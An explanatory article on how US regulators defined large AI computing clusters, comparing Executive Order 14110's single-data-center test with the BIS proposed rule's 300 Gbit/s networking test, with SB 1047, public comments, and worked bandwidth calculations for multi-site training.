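# Defining large AI computing clusters by networking speed instead of physical location

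## What is a large AI computing cluster, and why would a law define one?

An AI computing cluster is a group of computers that share a fast network and can work together on one job. The largest clusters train AI models by running them on enormous amounts of data, often for weeks or months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers inside each model. Governments that want to know who can build powerful AI have therefore taken an interest in these machines. Researchers use the term compute governance for overseeing AI by setting rules for its computing hardware. Some of these rules apply to whoever owns a cluster above a certain size, so they have to define a cluster. A US executive order of October 2023 counted only machines in a single data center. The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry out the order dropped this condition and defined a cluster by the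 speed of its network.

### From chip to site

The basic part of a cluster is the AI chip, a processor for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparing chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing hardware, lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses this figure to convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

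A server is one machine with several chips inside, often eight. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts. Servers stand in racks, and racks fill the halls of a data center. The US Department of Energy's Frontier supercomputer, for example, has 74 cabinets and 9,408 servers with four chips each, for a total of 37,632 chips, according to Epoch AI.

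Frontier is small by current standards. As of November 2026, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the AI data center with the most computing power, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest power capacity for computing equipment, at 1,037 megawatts. Sites like these are rarely a single building. Epoch AI found from blueprints and area measurements that plans for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, include eight buildings for computing equipment alone, on 3.5 square kilometers.

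Companies also join sites together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data center, though neither company has published the distances between its sites.

Each level has its own kind of network. Inside a server, short dedicated links connect the chips and carry far more data than any link outside it. The data center network, made up of cables and switches, connects the servers to each other. *GPU Cluster*, a glossary entry from the networking vendor Hedgehog, gives 800 gigabits per second for each chip as an example of what a current cluster needs from this network. Long-distance optical fiber carries data between sites. Much of the fiber in the United States is unused ("dark"), and Kryś and colleagues cite analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could use it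 to train models over much greater distances.

Each of these connections has a bandwidth and a latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the connection can carry per second. Network engineers measure it in bits, while file sizes are usually given in bytes, which are eight bits each. A link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) therefore carries 12.5 gigabytes per second. Sending one terabyte takes 80 seconds at that speed, about 27 seconds at 300 Gbit/s and 10 seconds at 800 Gbit/s. Latency is the delay before the data starts to arrive. Light in glass fiber travels roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a message between sites 1,000 kilometers apart takes about 5 milliseconds each way, and more bandwidth does not shorten that delay. The executive order and the proposed rule both specify a bandwidth but not a latency.

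### Totals and rates

Rules about AI computing use two measures that look alike. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts calculations done in total, as an odometer counts kilometers. OP/s is a rate, the number of operations that hardware can do each second. A FLOP figure describes a training run and an OP/s figure describes a machine. (The spelling "FLOPS" turns up for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

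The two US texts used 10^26 operations as the size of a notable training run and 10^20 operations per second (OP/s) as the size of a notable cluster. At its theoretical maximum speed, which is the sum of its chips' advertised peak speeds, such a cluster would finish the run in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real jobs run below this peak because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and parts fail. At 40% utilization, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

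How many chips it takes to reach 10^20 OP/s depends on the number format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts the original Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and closely related chips, at 2×10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 100,000 such chips reach the threshold. An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,000 are enough. Neither US text specifies a format, though the proposed rule does count a multiplication followed by an addition, the step that chips repeat throughout training, as two operations.

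Hardware has outgrown these figures. If all of Colossus 2 could work on one job in 8-bit arithmetic, it would pass 10^26 operations in under 13 hours at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about 32 hours at 40% utilization.

### Why regulators look at hardware

The case for compute governance is that computing power affects what a model can do and is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and that developers paid for it because larger training runs reliably produced better models. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one customer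 can use at a time, and its owner can always disconnect it.

Chips are also easy to count, at least in bulk. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built to estimate the capacity of 96 large AI data centers, which together hold 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Few organizations can afford a large data center. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion as of March 2025 and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use.

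Few firms take part at any stage. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that leading sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google a distant second. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a regulator trying to locate most of the hardware can start with those five companies.

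Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several objections themselves. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A satellite image shows that a data center exists but not what its chips are computing. Reports about strategic hardware could attract spies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

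These are reasons to expect less from hardware rules, but most do not make data, algorithms or talent easier to watch. Sastry and colleagues also warned that large-scale training would become harder to detect if developers could spread it across many data centers or do it on weaker hardware. The argument that hardware is easier to watch rests on the assumption that training happens on big machines in big buildings, and a definition of a cluster can rest on the same assumption.

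### Rules about training and rules about owning

A rule can base its duties on a training run or on a piece of hardware. The European Union's AI Act does the first. According to Ansari, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and adds obligations for its developer, once training has used more than 10^25 operations. A cluster of 10^20 OP/s running at 40% utilization reaches this threshold in about three days, but owning the cluster does not trigger it.

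Executive Order 14110, issued by the US in 2023, set reporting requirements for both large AI models and large computing clusters. Companies developing the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it remains the clearest example of a rule that used both triggers.

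Adding a hardware trigger gives earlier and more reliable notice than a training-run trigger alone. A training-run trigger can also cover planned runs, and under the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), companies would report each quarter on runs planned for the next six months. But only the developer knows its plans, and it can change them quickly. A cluster needs land, permits, a power supply and billions of dollars of equipment before any training begins, and once it is built, others can check its capacity.

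A hardware rule also covers companies that own hardware but don't train models on it. This matters because cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, for example, owns the New Carlisle site and is widely reported to have built it for Anthropic. A training-run rule would require Anthropic to report the models it trained there, while a hardware rule would require Amazon to report the site even if Amazon never trained a model on it. With both rules, the government could compare the two companies' reports.

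The two thresholds do not cover the same projects. A cluster of 10^19 OP/s, a tenth of the hardware threshold, can reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days at 40% utilization. Conversely, a very large cluster may spend all its time answering users' questions. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI computing already went to running finished models. A regulator can therefore learn an owner's computing capacity from a hardware report, but little about how the owner is using it.

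The burden looked light at the time because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the 2024 rule, estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019, so the rule would have covered more companies each year unless the department raised the thresholds. The order told the department to keep them up to date.

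### Where does one cluster stop?

A training run has a fairly natural boundary because it produces one model, but hardware does not. People who count clusters professionally disagree about where one cluster ends and another begins.

Pilz and colleagues had to define an AI supercomputer when they built a dataset of about 500 of them. They considered four definitions: chips in one building, chips on one campus, chips within a fixed distance such as two or five miles, and any set of chips capable of training a large model, wherever they are. They rejected the single building because well-connected chips often span several buildings on a campus, and the fixed distance because they rarely knew the machines' exact locations. The last definition comes closest to what people care about, but applying it requires network details that owners almost never publish. They chose the campus, but they could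 not tell whether 20 of their entries were on one campus or several, and they judged another eight to be spread over more than one place.

Other sources set different boundaries. For its list of data centers, Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart), whether or not a network connects them. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks both single campuses and "AI supercomputers" made of several campuses joined by fast links. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart.

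Counting chips is not enough to define a large cluster either. Epoch AI points out in its database of such systems that some owners build large collections of AI chips without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs. Pilz and colleagues chose to include these collections because an owner can upgrade the network later for perhaps 10–20% of what the whole system cost. That is sensible for a dataset, but a law might reasonably exclude such a system until its owner installs the faster network.

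When a cluster's boundary is unclear, a researcher can add a note to a spreadsheet, but in a law the boundary determines who has to report. Suppose a company owns two campuses 50 kilometers apart, each with 60,000 H100s, and connects them with fiber. In 16-bit arithmetic, each campus has a theoretical maximum of about 6×10^19 OP/s, which is below the 10^20 threshold, but together they exceed it with about 1.2×10^20. The company has either one reportable cluster or none, depending on whether the rule defines a cluster by the distance between the campuses or by the fiber connecting them.

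## What changed when US regulators dropped the single-data-center condition?

The company with two campuses has a reportable cluster under only one of the two US texts. President Biden's order and the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed eleven months later both set a threshold of 10^20 OP/s, but they differ on which machines an owner must count toward it.

Section 4.2(b) of the order applies to machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s (Federal Register, 2023). BIS dropped the co-location condition and raised the speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s in its proposed rule, which would have become section 702.7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

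| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Proposed 15 CFR 702.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | No condition |
| Data center networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum | 10^20 OP/s | More than 10^20 OP/s |
| Sparsity | No instruction | Does not count |
| Multiplication plus addition | No instruction | Two operations |
| Who reports | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a cluster | US persons who acquire, develop or come into possession of one, or plan to within six months |

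BIS was entitled to make these changes because Biden's order had required the Commerce Department to write its own technical conditions and update them regularly. The order's definition applied only until the department issued its own.

### The wording, piece by piece

Both texts start from a "set of machines". Neither defines "machine", though the natural reading is a server. The list of definitions in BIS's proposal includes ordinary terms such as "company" and "United States", but not "machines", "transitively connected" or "data center networking". Its entry for "large-scale computing cluster" only points back to the thresholds. Both texts apply to any cluster that "has" a qualifying set, so attaching slow machines to a fast cluster would not exempt it, because the fast part would still qualify.

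"Transitively connected" is a term from mathematics. If server A has a link to B, and B has a link to C, then A and C are connected even though no cable runs between them. A rule about clusters needs this idea because servers in a data center mostly reach each other through switches, and no large cluster would meet a rule that required a direct link between every pair of servers.

Suppose four servers, A, B, C and D, are connected in a row. The links from A to B and from B to C run at 400 Gbit/s, and the link from C to D runs at 200 Gbit/s. Under the order, all four belong to one set if they are in the same data center. Under the proposal, D is excluded because its only link is too slow. But the proposal doesn't require the servers to share a data center, so the chain can continue from site to site as long as every link is fast enough. A campus in Ohio could therefore belong to the same cluster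 as a campus in Texas to which it has no direct link.

The "theoretical maximum" is the sum of the chips' advertised peak speeds, so idle chips count in full and the efficiency of the owner's software doesn't matter. This helps a regulator because an owner can calculate the figure from its purchase records, and BIS could check the arithmetic without testing the machines. But 100,000 chips have the same theoretical maximum whether their network is poor or excellent, so only the networking condition distinguishes the two cases.

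The proposal's phrase "without sparsity" specifies which peak speed to count, which the order did not. Some chips, including the H100, can skip half of their multiplications when two out of every four numbers in a model are zero. Nvidia advertises peak speeds with this feature switched on, which are twice the ordinary speeds, although developers seldom use it in training. Reaching 10^20 OP/s takes about 25,000 H100s at the higher 8-bit speed and about 50,000 at the ordinary one. An owner of 30,000 H100s could not have told from the order which speed to use, but would have been below the threshold under the proposal.

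### Two campuses and one link

If a 400 Gbit/s link connects the two campuses in the earlier example, each with a theoretical maximum of 0.6×10^20 OP/s, the owner has nothing to report under the order. The order treats each campus separately and neither reaches 10^20 OP/s, so even a link ten times as fast would make no difference. Under the proposal, the owner has one reportable cluster if the link counts as data center networking, because the link is faster than 300 Gbit/s and the campuses have a combined maximum of 1.2×10^20 OP/s.

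The higher bandwidth threshold, by contrast, narrows the definition. The table compares four cases in which the network inside each of the two campuses is faster than 300 Gbit/s.

| Hardware | Under the order | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One data center, 1.2×10^20 OP/s, 400 Gbit/s network | Reportable | Reportable |
| One data center, 1.2×10^20 OP/s, 200 Gbit/s network | Reportable | Not reportable |
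| Two campuses of 0.6×10^20 OP/s, 400 Gbit/s link | Not reportable | Reportable, if the link counts |
| Two campuses of 0.6×10^20 OP/s, 200 Gbit/s link | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The proposal therefore covered some hardware that the order missed and excluded some that the order covered. It also made the number of buildings on a campus irrelevant. Large campuses often have several buildings, and the order did not specify whether eight buildings behind one fence were a "single datacenter" or eight. An owner with 0.3×10^20 OP/s in each building might have argued that it had no reportable cluster.

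The two-campus result assumes 16-bit arithmetic. If the owner has to use the 8-bit figure, which is twice as high, each campus is reportable by itself under the order, and dropping the co-location condition only merges the two clusters into one of 2.4×10^20 OP/s. The merger still affects what the government learns, because owners had to report where each cluster was, and a cluster spanning two campuses has no single location.

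A definition based on networking also gives owners a new way to cross the threshold. Under the order, an owner could cross it only by putting more computing power into one data center, whereas the proposal would have let the owner of the two campuses cross it by switching on a fiber link, without buying more chips. Because companies had to report their plans for the next six months, the people filing the reports would have needed to follow network plans as well as chip orders.

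Biden's order also used the co-location wording in a part about foreign customers of US cloud companies. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report certain training runs by these customers. Until the department set its own conditions, a run would count only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the single-data-center definition. Read literally, this test would not have covered a model of any size that a foreign customer trained across the two campuses. For US developers, runs above 10^26 operations counted wherever they took place. BIS's proposal covered only US companies' reporting duties and left the wording on foreign customers unchanged.

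### What BIS told the public

BIS did not explain why it had removed the co-location condition or why it chose 300 Gbit/s. In the request for comments that accompanied the rule in the Federal Register, it wrote that it had included the technical conditions from the order. It then listed "proposed updated collection parameters" and invited comments on them. Readers had to compare the list with the order to see that a condition was missing.

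The notice does not establish why the department dropped the single-data-center condition. The only hint is a general statement that the department expected to update the conditions "based on technological advancements", which might include training across several sites. It is just as possible that the drafters wanted to avoid arguments about what a single data center is, or that they thought a network speed was enough by itself.

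BIS also described the new test in two different ways. The request for comments refers to machines connected by "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, while the text of the regulation says "data center networking". For the two campuses, this difference matters most, because a fiber link between them is networking by any definition but may not be "data center networking". That phrase might mean only the network inside a data center, in which case the link would not count and the proposal would reach little further than the order did, despite the deletion. It might also mean the kind of networking that data centers use, including the links between them.

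The broader reading seems more likely, because under the narrower one, deleting the co-location condition would have changed almost nothing. But BIS copied the phrase from the order, where it appeared next to the co-location condition and nobody had to decide its scope. If BIS had finalized the rule in this form, the regulation's wording would have bound companies, and the looser wording in the request for comments would have been at most evidence of what BIS meant.

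BIS's estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds does not help measure the change, because it gives one range for training runs and clusters together. BIS did not estimate how many companies owned a large enough cluster, or how many would have to report only because the co-location condition was dropped. The source it cited alongside the estimate is a list of large AI models, which provides evidence about training runs but very little about how companies connect their data centers.

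Law firms' summaries of the proposal for clients focused on the numerical thresholds. A footnote in Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes the cluster threshold as higher than the order's, comparing 300 Gbit/s with 100 Gbit/s, but does not mention the location change. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* reduces the test to clusters "networked at 300 Gbit/s or faster" with at least 10^20 operations per second. A client who read only Mayer Brown's footnote would have concluded that the definition had become narrower, although dropping the single-data-center condition could have broadened it for a client with two linked campuses.

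### California had already left it out

Months before BIS proposed its rule, SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, had already defined a computing cluster without requiring co-location. The machines in a cluster had to be connected, directly or through other machines, by data center networking faster than 100 Gbit/s. Together they had to have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 OP/s and be usable for training AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee printed this definition in its analysis of the bill in spring 2024, and the wording was the same in July, when the law firm Orrick (2024) summarized the bill.

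The bill's definition is plainly modeled on the executive order's. It uses the same unusual phrase, "transitively connected", and the same two numbers, but omits the single-data-center condition. Because the bill kept the lower bandwidth figure, it would have reached further than the federal proposal. A 200 Gbit/s link would have been enough to join the two campuses in California if a link between sites counts as data center networking, which neither the bill nor the federal proposal makes clear.

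The order and the proposed rule required a cluster's owner to report it to the government, while the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have given a cluster's operator duties toward its customers. Before a customer bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to assess whether the customer intended to do so. A definition limited to one data center would have been a particular weakness in the bill, since a cloud company could rent capacity at several sites to the same customer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, less than three weeks after BIS published its proposal.

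### What the comments dealt with

BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024, and particularly wanted them on three subjects, one of which was the thresholds. Three business associations, a think tank and two nonprofits concerned with risks from AI were among the respondents. None of these six organizations discussed the removal of the co-location condition or the 300 Gbit/s figure.

The business associations wrote mostly about paperwork. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, both asked to report once or twice a year instead of every quarter. On thresholds, they wanted a consistent way of counting compute and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Those principles cover how to add up the operations in a training run, so they would not have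 helped an owner decide whether two campuses are one cluster.

BIS's text did not make clear whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster that it had already reported. CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), all asked about this. The order applied to anyone who "possesses" a cluster, but BIS wrote "coming into possession of", which sounds like a single event. CCIA proposed that if nothing had changed, a company should only have to confirm that the cluster was still in operation. With a definition based on networking, though, BIS would also have needed to decide which changes count, because an owner can enlarge a cluster by linking it to another site, which would make the total in an earlier report wrong.

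The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) went further and rejected computing thresholds altogether. The think tank argued that some models trained with little computing power could be more dangerous than others trained with a great deal, so BIS should ask for reports based on what models can do. This objection is reasonable for training runs but harder to apply to hardware, because a cluster has no abilities to test until someone has trained a model on it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, accepted computing power as an interim threshold in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), but said BIS should revise the threshold over time.

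The most useful comment on networking came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Under the proposal, after a company notified BIS of a large model or cluster, BIS would send it questions on four required topics, all about models and their risks. MIRI asked for a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. Owners would list their chips, describe the connections between them and report each cluster's power use. They would also provide information on customers whose use of computing power fell below the reporting threshold, since this might be a sign that someone was trying to avoid reporting.

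With details of the connections, BIS could have judged for itself where a cluster ended. But it would have sent questions only to companies that had already notified it. An owner that decided its two campuses were separate clusters, and had nothing else to report, would not have notified BIS and so would not have been questioned.

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed that BIS set up a national registry of large collections of AI chips. Chaudhry wrote the comment for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He defined a large collection by quoting the executive order, including its single-data-center condition and 100 Gbit/s threshold, both of which had just been dropped in the rule he was commenting on. His registry would have left out the two campuses, which the rule might have covered.

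In a footnote, however, Chaudhry suggested that a threshold of 10^19 OP/s might be more appropriate because, to the nearest order of magnitude, that is the speed needed to complete a run of 10^26 operations in one quarter. He also calculated that a cluster of 10^20 OP/s could reach the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, 10^23 operations, in 1,000 seconds. Each of the two campuses has six times the computing power of the suggested threshold, so each would have been reportable by itself, whatever the link between them.

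Lowering the threshold is another way to catch an owner who spreads hardware over several sites, and it doesn't require anyone to decide where one cluster ends. It would also lead to more reports. About 10,000 H100s reach 10^19 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 5,000 do in 8-bit arithmetic. An owner could still stay below the threshold by using more and smaller sites, although each extra site would add to the cost.

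### What became of the rule

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. This did not automatically cancel the proposed rule, because BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defense, and an older executive order had authorized BIS to use it. But BIS had written the rule to carry out instructions that were no longer in force.

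The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems never to have finalized its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. As of February 2026, a site that matches proposed rules with final ones had no match for it. If BIS issued no final rule, the 300 Gbit/s definition never bound any company.

The government collected some information before the revocation. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the largest models. The order's own definition applied then, so a surveyed company that owned several linked sites had to count the computing power in each data center separately.

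## Why does training one model depend on the speed of the network?

A legal definition can use network speed instead of location only if machines joined by a slow connection cannot usefully train one model together. This is true with ordinary training methods. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes high-bandwidth communication between chips as a key requirement for training the most advanced AI systems. But the amount of bandwidth needed depends on the model, the hardware and how the developer runs the training.

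### One training step

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training is a long series of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of tokens, often several million, and then slightly change all the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

A step starts with the forward pass, in which the model predicts each token in the batch from the tokens before it and the software measures the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, the software works from the model's last layer to its first, calculating how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The full set of these changes is called the gradient. It contains one number per parameter, so the gradient of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

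*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single chip would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, on a trillion tokens. Developers therefore put copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each group a share of the batch. Each group computes a gradient from its share, and the gradients differ because the shares contain different text.

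Before the next step, all the groups average their gradients and make the same change to their copies of the model. Without this averaging, the copies would diverge, and the developer would end up with many models, each trained on a fraction of the data. The next step has to use the updated parameters, so the chips sit idle if the average arrives late.

### How the groups average their gradients

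In the simplest method, each group would send its whole gradient to all the others. With 100 groups and a 140-gigabyte gradient, each group would send almost 14 terabytes at every step. Developers avoid this with an operation called all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all the groups and returns the total to each group. For large gradients, the software usually arranges the groups in a ring.

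Suppose there are K groups. Each cuts its gradient into K pieces. In the first K − 1 rounds, each group passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on in the next round. Each group then holds one finished piece, and in another K − 1 rounds the finished pieces travel around the ring until every group has all of them. Each group has sent 2(K − 1) pieces, and each piece is 1/K of the gradient:

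data sent by each group = 2(K − 1)/K × size of the gradient

In a ring of two groups, each group sends one gradient's worth of data. With four groups, each sends 1.5 times as much, and the amount never reaches twice the gradient's size, however many groups join. *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020) credits Patarasuk and a co-author with proving in 2009 that no all-reduce method uses bandwidth better than a ring. But the slowest link in a ring sets the time for the whole exchange, according to *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024). A single 100 Gbit/s connection in a ring of 400 Gbit/s connections limits every group to 100 Gbit/s.

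K can be the number of chips, servers or whole sites. With two sites, the chips at each site can first average their gradients over the fast local network, so only one combined gradient per site has to cross the long link. K is then 2 for the traffic between sites, even if each site has thousands of chips.

Avesani and colleagues measured how long averaging took on a cluster of seven machines, each with one chip and a 10 Gbit/s link. With two machines, averaging took 170 milliseconds, or 15% of each step. With all seven, it took 340 milliseconds, or about 24%, and the cluster trained only 4.69 times as fast as one machine. The model was about the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. If its gradient was 256 megabytes, the formula gives 205 and 351 milliseconds, reasonably close to the measured times.

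### Three ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips gets a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. This alone isn't enough for large models because they don't fit on one chip. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Avesani and colleagues put the total memory needed for training at four to ten times the size of the model. Developers therefore also divide the model, either by splitting every layer across several chips (tensor parallelism) or by giving each group of chips a few consecutive layers (pipeline parallelism). In both cases, the chips exchange activations, the intermediate results that layers pass to each other.

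| | Data parallelism | Tensor parallelism | Pipeline parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip or group holds | A copy of the model | A slice of every layer | A few consecutive layers |
| It sends | The gradient | Activations | Activations and their gradients |
| To | All other copies | All chips that share the layer | The neighboring groups |
| How often | Once per step | Four times per layer for each portion of the batch | Once forward and once back for each portion of the batch |
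| Usual network | Between servers, possibly between sites | Inside a server or rack | Between servers, possibly between sites |

Tensor parallelism puts by far the heaviest load on the network. In an example by Avesani and colleagues, eight chips share a GPT-2-sized model and have to combine 50 megabytes of activations every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. By the ring formula, each chip would have to send about 470 Gbit/s to keep up, even though the model is very small and the chips are modest. The chips can't do much else in the meantime, because the next calculation needs the result. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, calculates that with one type of Google chip, most models can be split across only 8 to 16 chips in this way before communication becomes the bottleneck.

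Pipeline parallelism sends less data, and each group sends it only to neighboring groups. Its main drawback is that each group must wait for the one before it to finish its layers. Developers reduce the waiting by splitting the batch into micro-batches, so the first group can start on the next micro-batch while the second works on the previous one.

Large training runs combine the three methods and match each one to a level of the network. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) concludes that only data and pipeline parallelism are practical between sites. It lists the fastest commercial equipment as 800 Gbit/s per port within a campus and 200 Gbit/s per port between sites up to about 40 kilometers apart. Connections between ordinary rented cloud machines are much slower, at about 11 Gbit/s within a region and 1.4 to 5 Gbit/s between regions.

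### Computing time and sending time

Whether a link is fast enough depends on how long the chips need for their own work. There is a standard estimate for this:

computing time per step = 6 × parameters × tokens per batch ÷ achieved FLOP per second

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. According to *ScAn-Bench* (2026), the forward pass takes about 2 and the backward pass about 4. The estimate leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to each other, but this was only about 2% of the total in a recent run described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

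The hardware's achieved speed is its peak speed times its utilization, which varies a lot. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) gives 40–70% for the largest models, while Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports 17–55% for notable models. The Beam run reached 21% in its main training phase. It used Nvidia B300 chips, which have a peak speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than twice the H100's.

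Training a model with 70 billion parameters on batches of 4 million tokens takes 1.68×10^18 operations per step. Two sites with 1,024 H100s each have a combined peak of about 2×10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilization they need about 2.1 seconds to compute a step. Each site then has to send 140 gigabytes to the other, which takes 3.7 seconds at 300 Gbit/s, 11 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

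Some of this time doesn't lengthen the step, because the chips can compute while the data travels. The backward pass finishes the last layer's part of the gradient first, and *Shuffle-Exchange Brings Faster* (2020) describes how software can send each layer's part as soon as it is ready. The backward pass takes two thirds of the computing time. Some systems also move the second half of the all-reduce into the next step's forward pass, so in the best case the whole step is available for sending. A step then takes as long as the slower of computing and sending, instead of the sum of both. In practice the overlap is only partial. For example, if a group adds up gradients from several micro-batches, the total isn't final until the last one, which leaves less time for sending.

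The table applies both extremes to a complete run on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. This run takes 3.75 million steps, or 90 days of pure computing at the two sites.

| Link between the sites | Sending time per step | Whole run without overlap | Whole run with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gbit/s | 1.4 seconds | 151 days | 90 days |
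| 300 Gbit/s | 3.7 seconds | 252 days | 162 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | 11 seconds | 576 days | 486 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 133 years | 133 years |

One of the sites could do the same run alone in 180 days. At 300 Gbit/s, adding the second site shortens the run by at most 18 days, and makes it longer if the sites can't compute and transfer data at the same time. At 100 Gbit/s, the run would finish sooner without the second site. To work together at full speed, the sites need a link that can carry 140 gigabytes in 2.1 seconds, or about 540 Gbit/s.

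The second example is a cluster at the threshold in the US texts, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 OP/s, split into two equal halves. It trains a dense model with a trillion parameters, all of which are used for every token. Each batch has 60 million tokens, close to the 63 million that Epoch AI reports for DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model. A step takes 3.6×10^20 operations, or 9 seconds at 40% utilization. The gradient is 2 terabytes, and sending it over one 300 Gbit/s link takes 53 seconds. Even if communication fully overlapped with computation, the chips would be idle for more than 80% of the time, and a step would take longer than the 18 seconds either half would need alone.

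Ordinary training at full speed needs about 1,800 Gbit/s between these two halves, or six links of 300 Gbit/s. This is very little inside a data center. Epoch AI counts 28,800 Gbit/s of network ports on a single NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 chips. Between sites 40 kilometers apart, it would take nine of the 200 Gbit/s ports that Chen and colleagues list. Each of those ports is below 300 Gbit/s, but the nine together are well above it, so it matters whether a rule's figure refers to one link or to the total.

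### Sending activations instead of gradients

A developer could also put the first half of the model's layers at one site and the second half at the other. The link would then carry activations, and the traffic would grow with the size of the batch instead of the size of the model. For every token, one list of numbers crosses the link in the forward pass and another comes back in the backward pass. Each list has as many numbers as the model's width, which is 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A batch of 4 million tokens produces about 66 gigabytes in each direction, less than half the size of the gradient. A 300 Gbit/s link can carry this in under 1.8 seconds, just within the 2.1 seconds that the computing takes.

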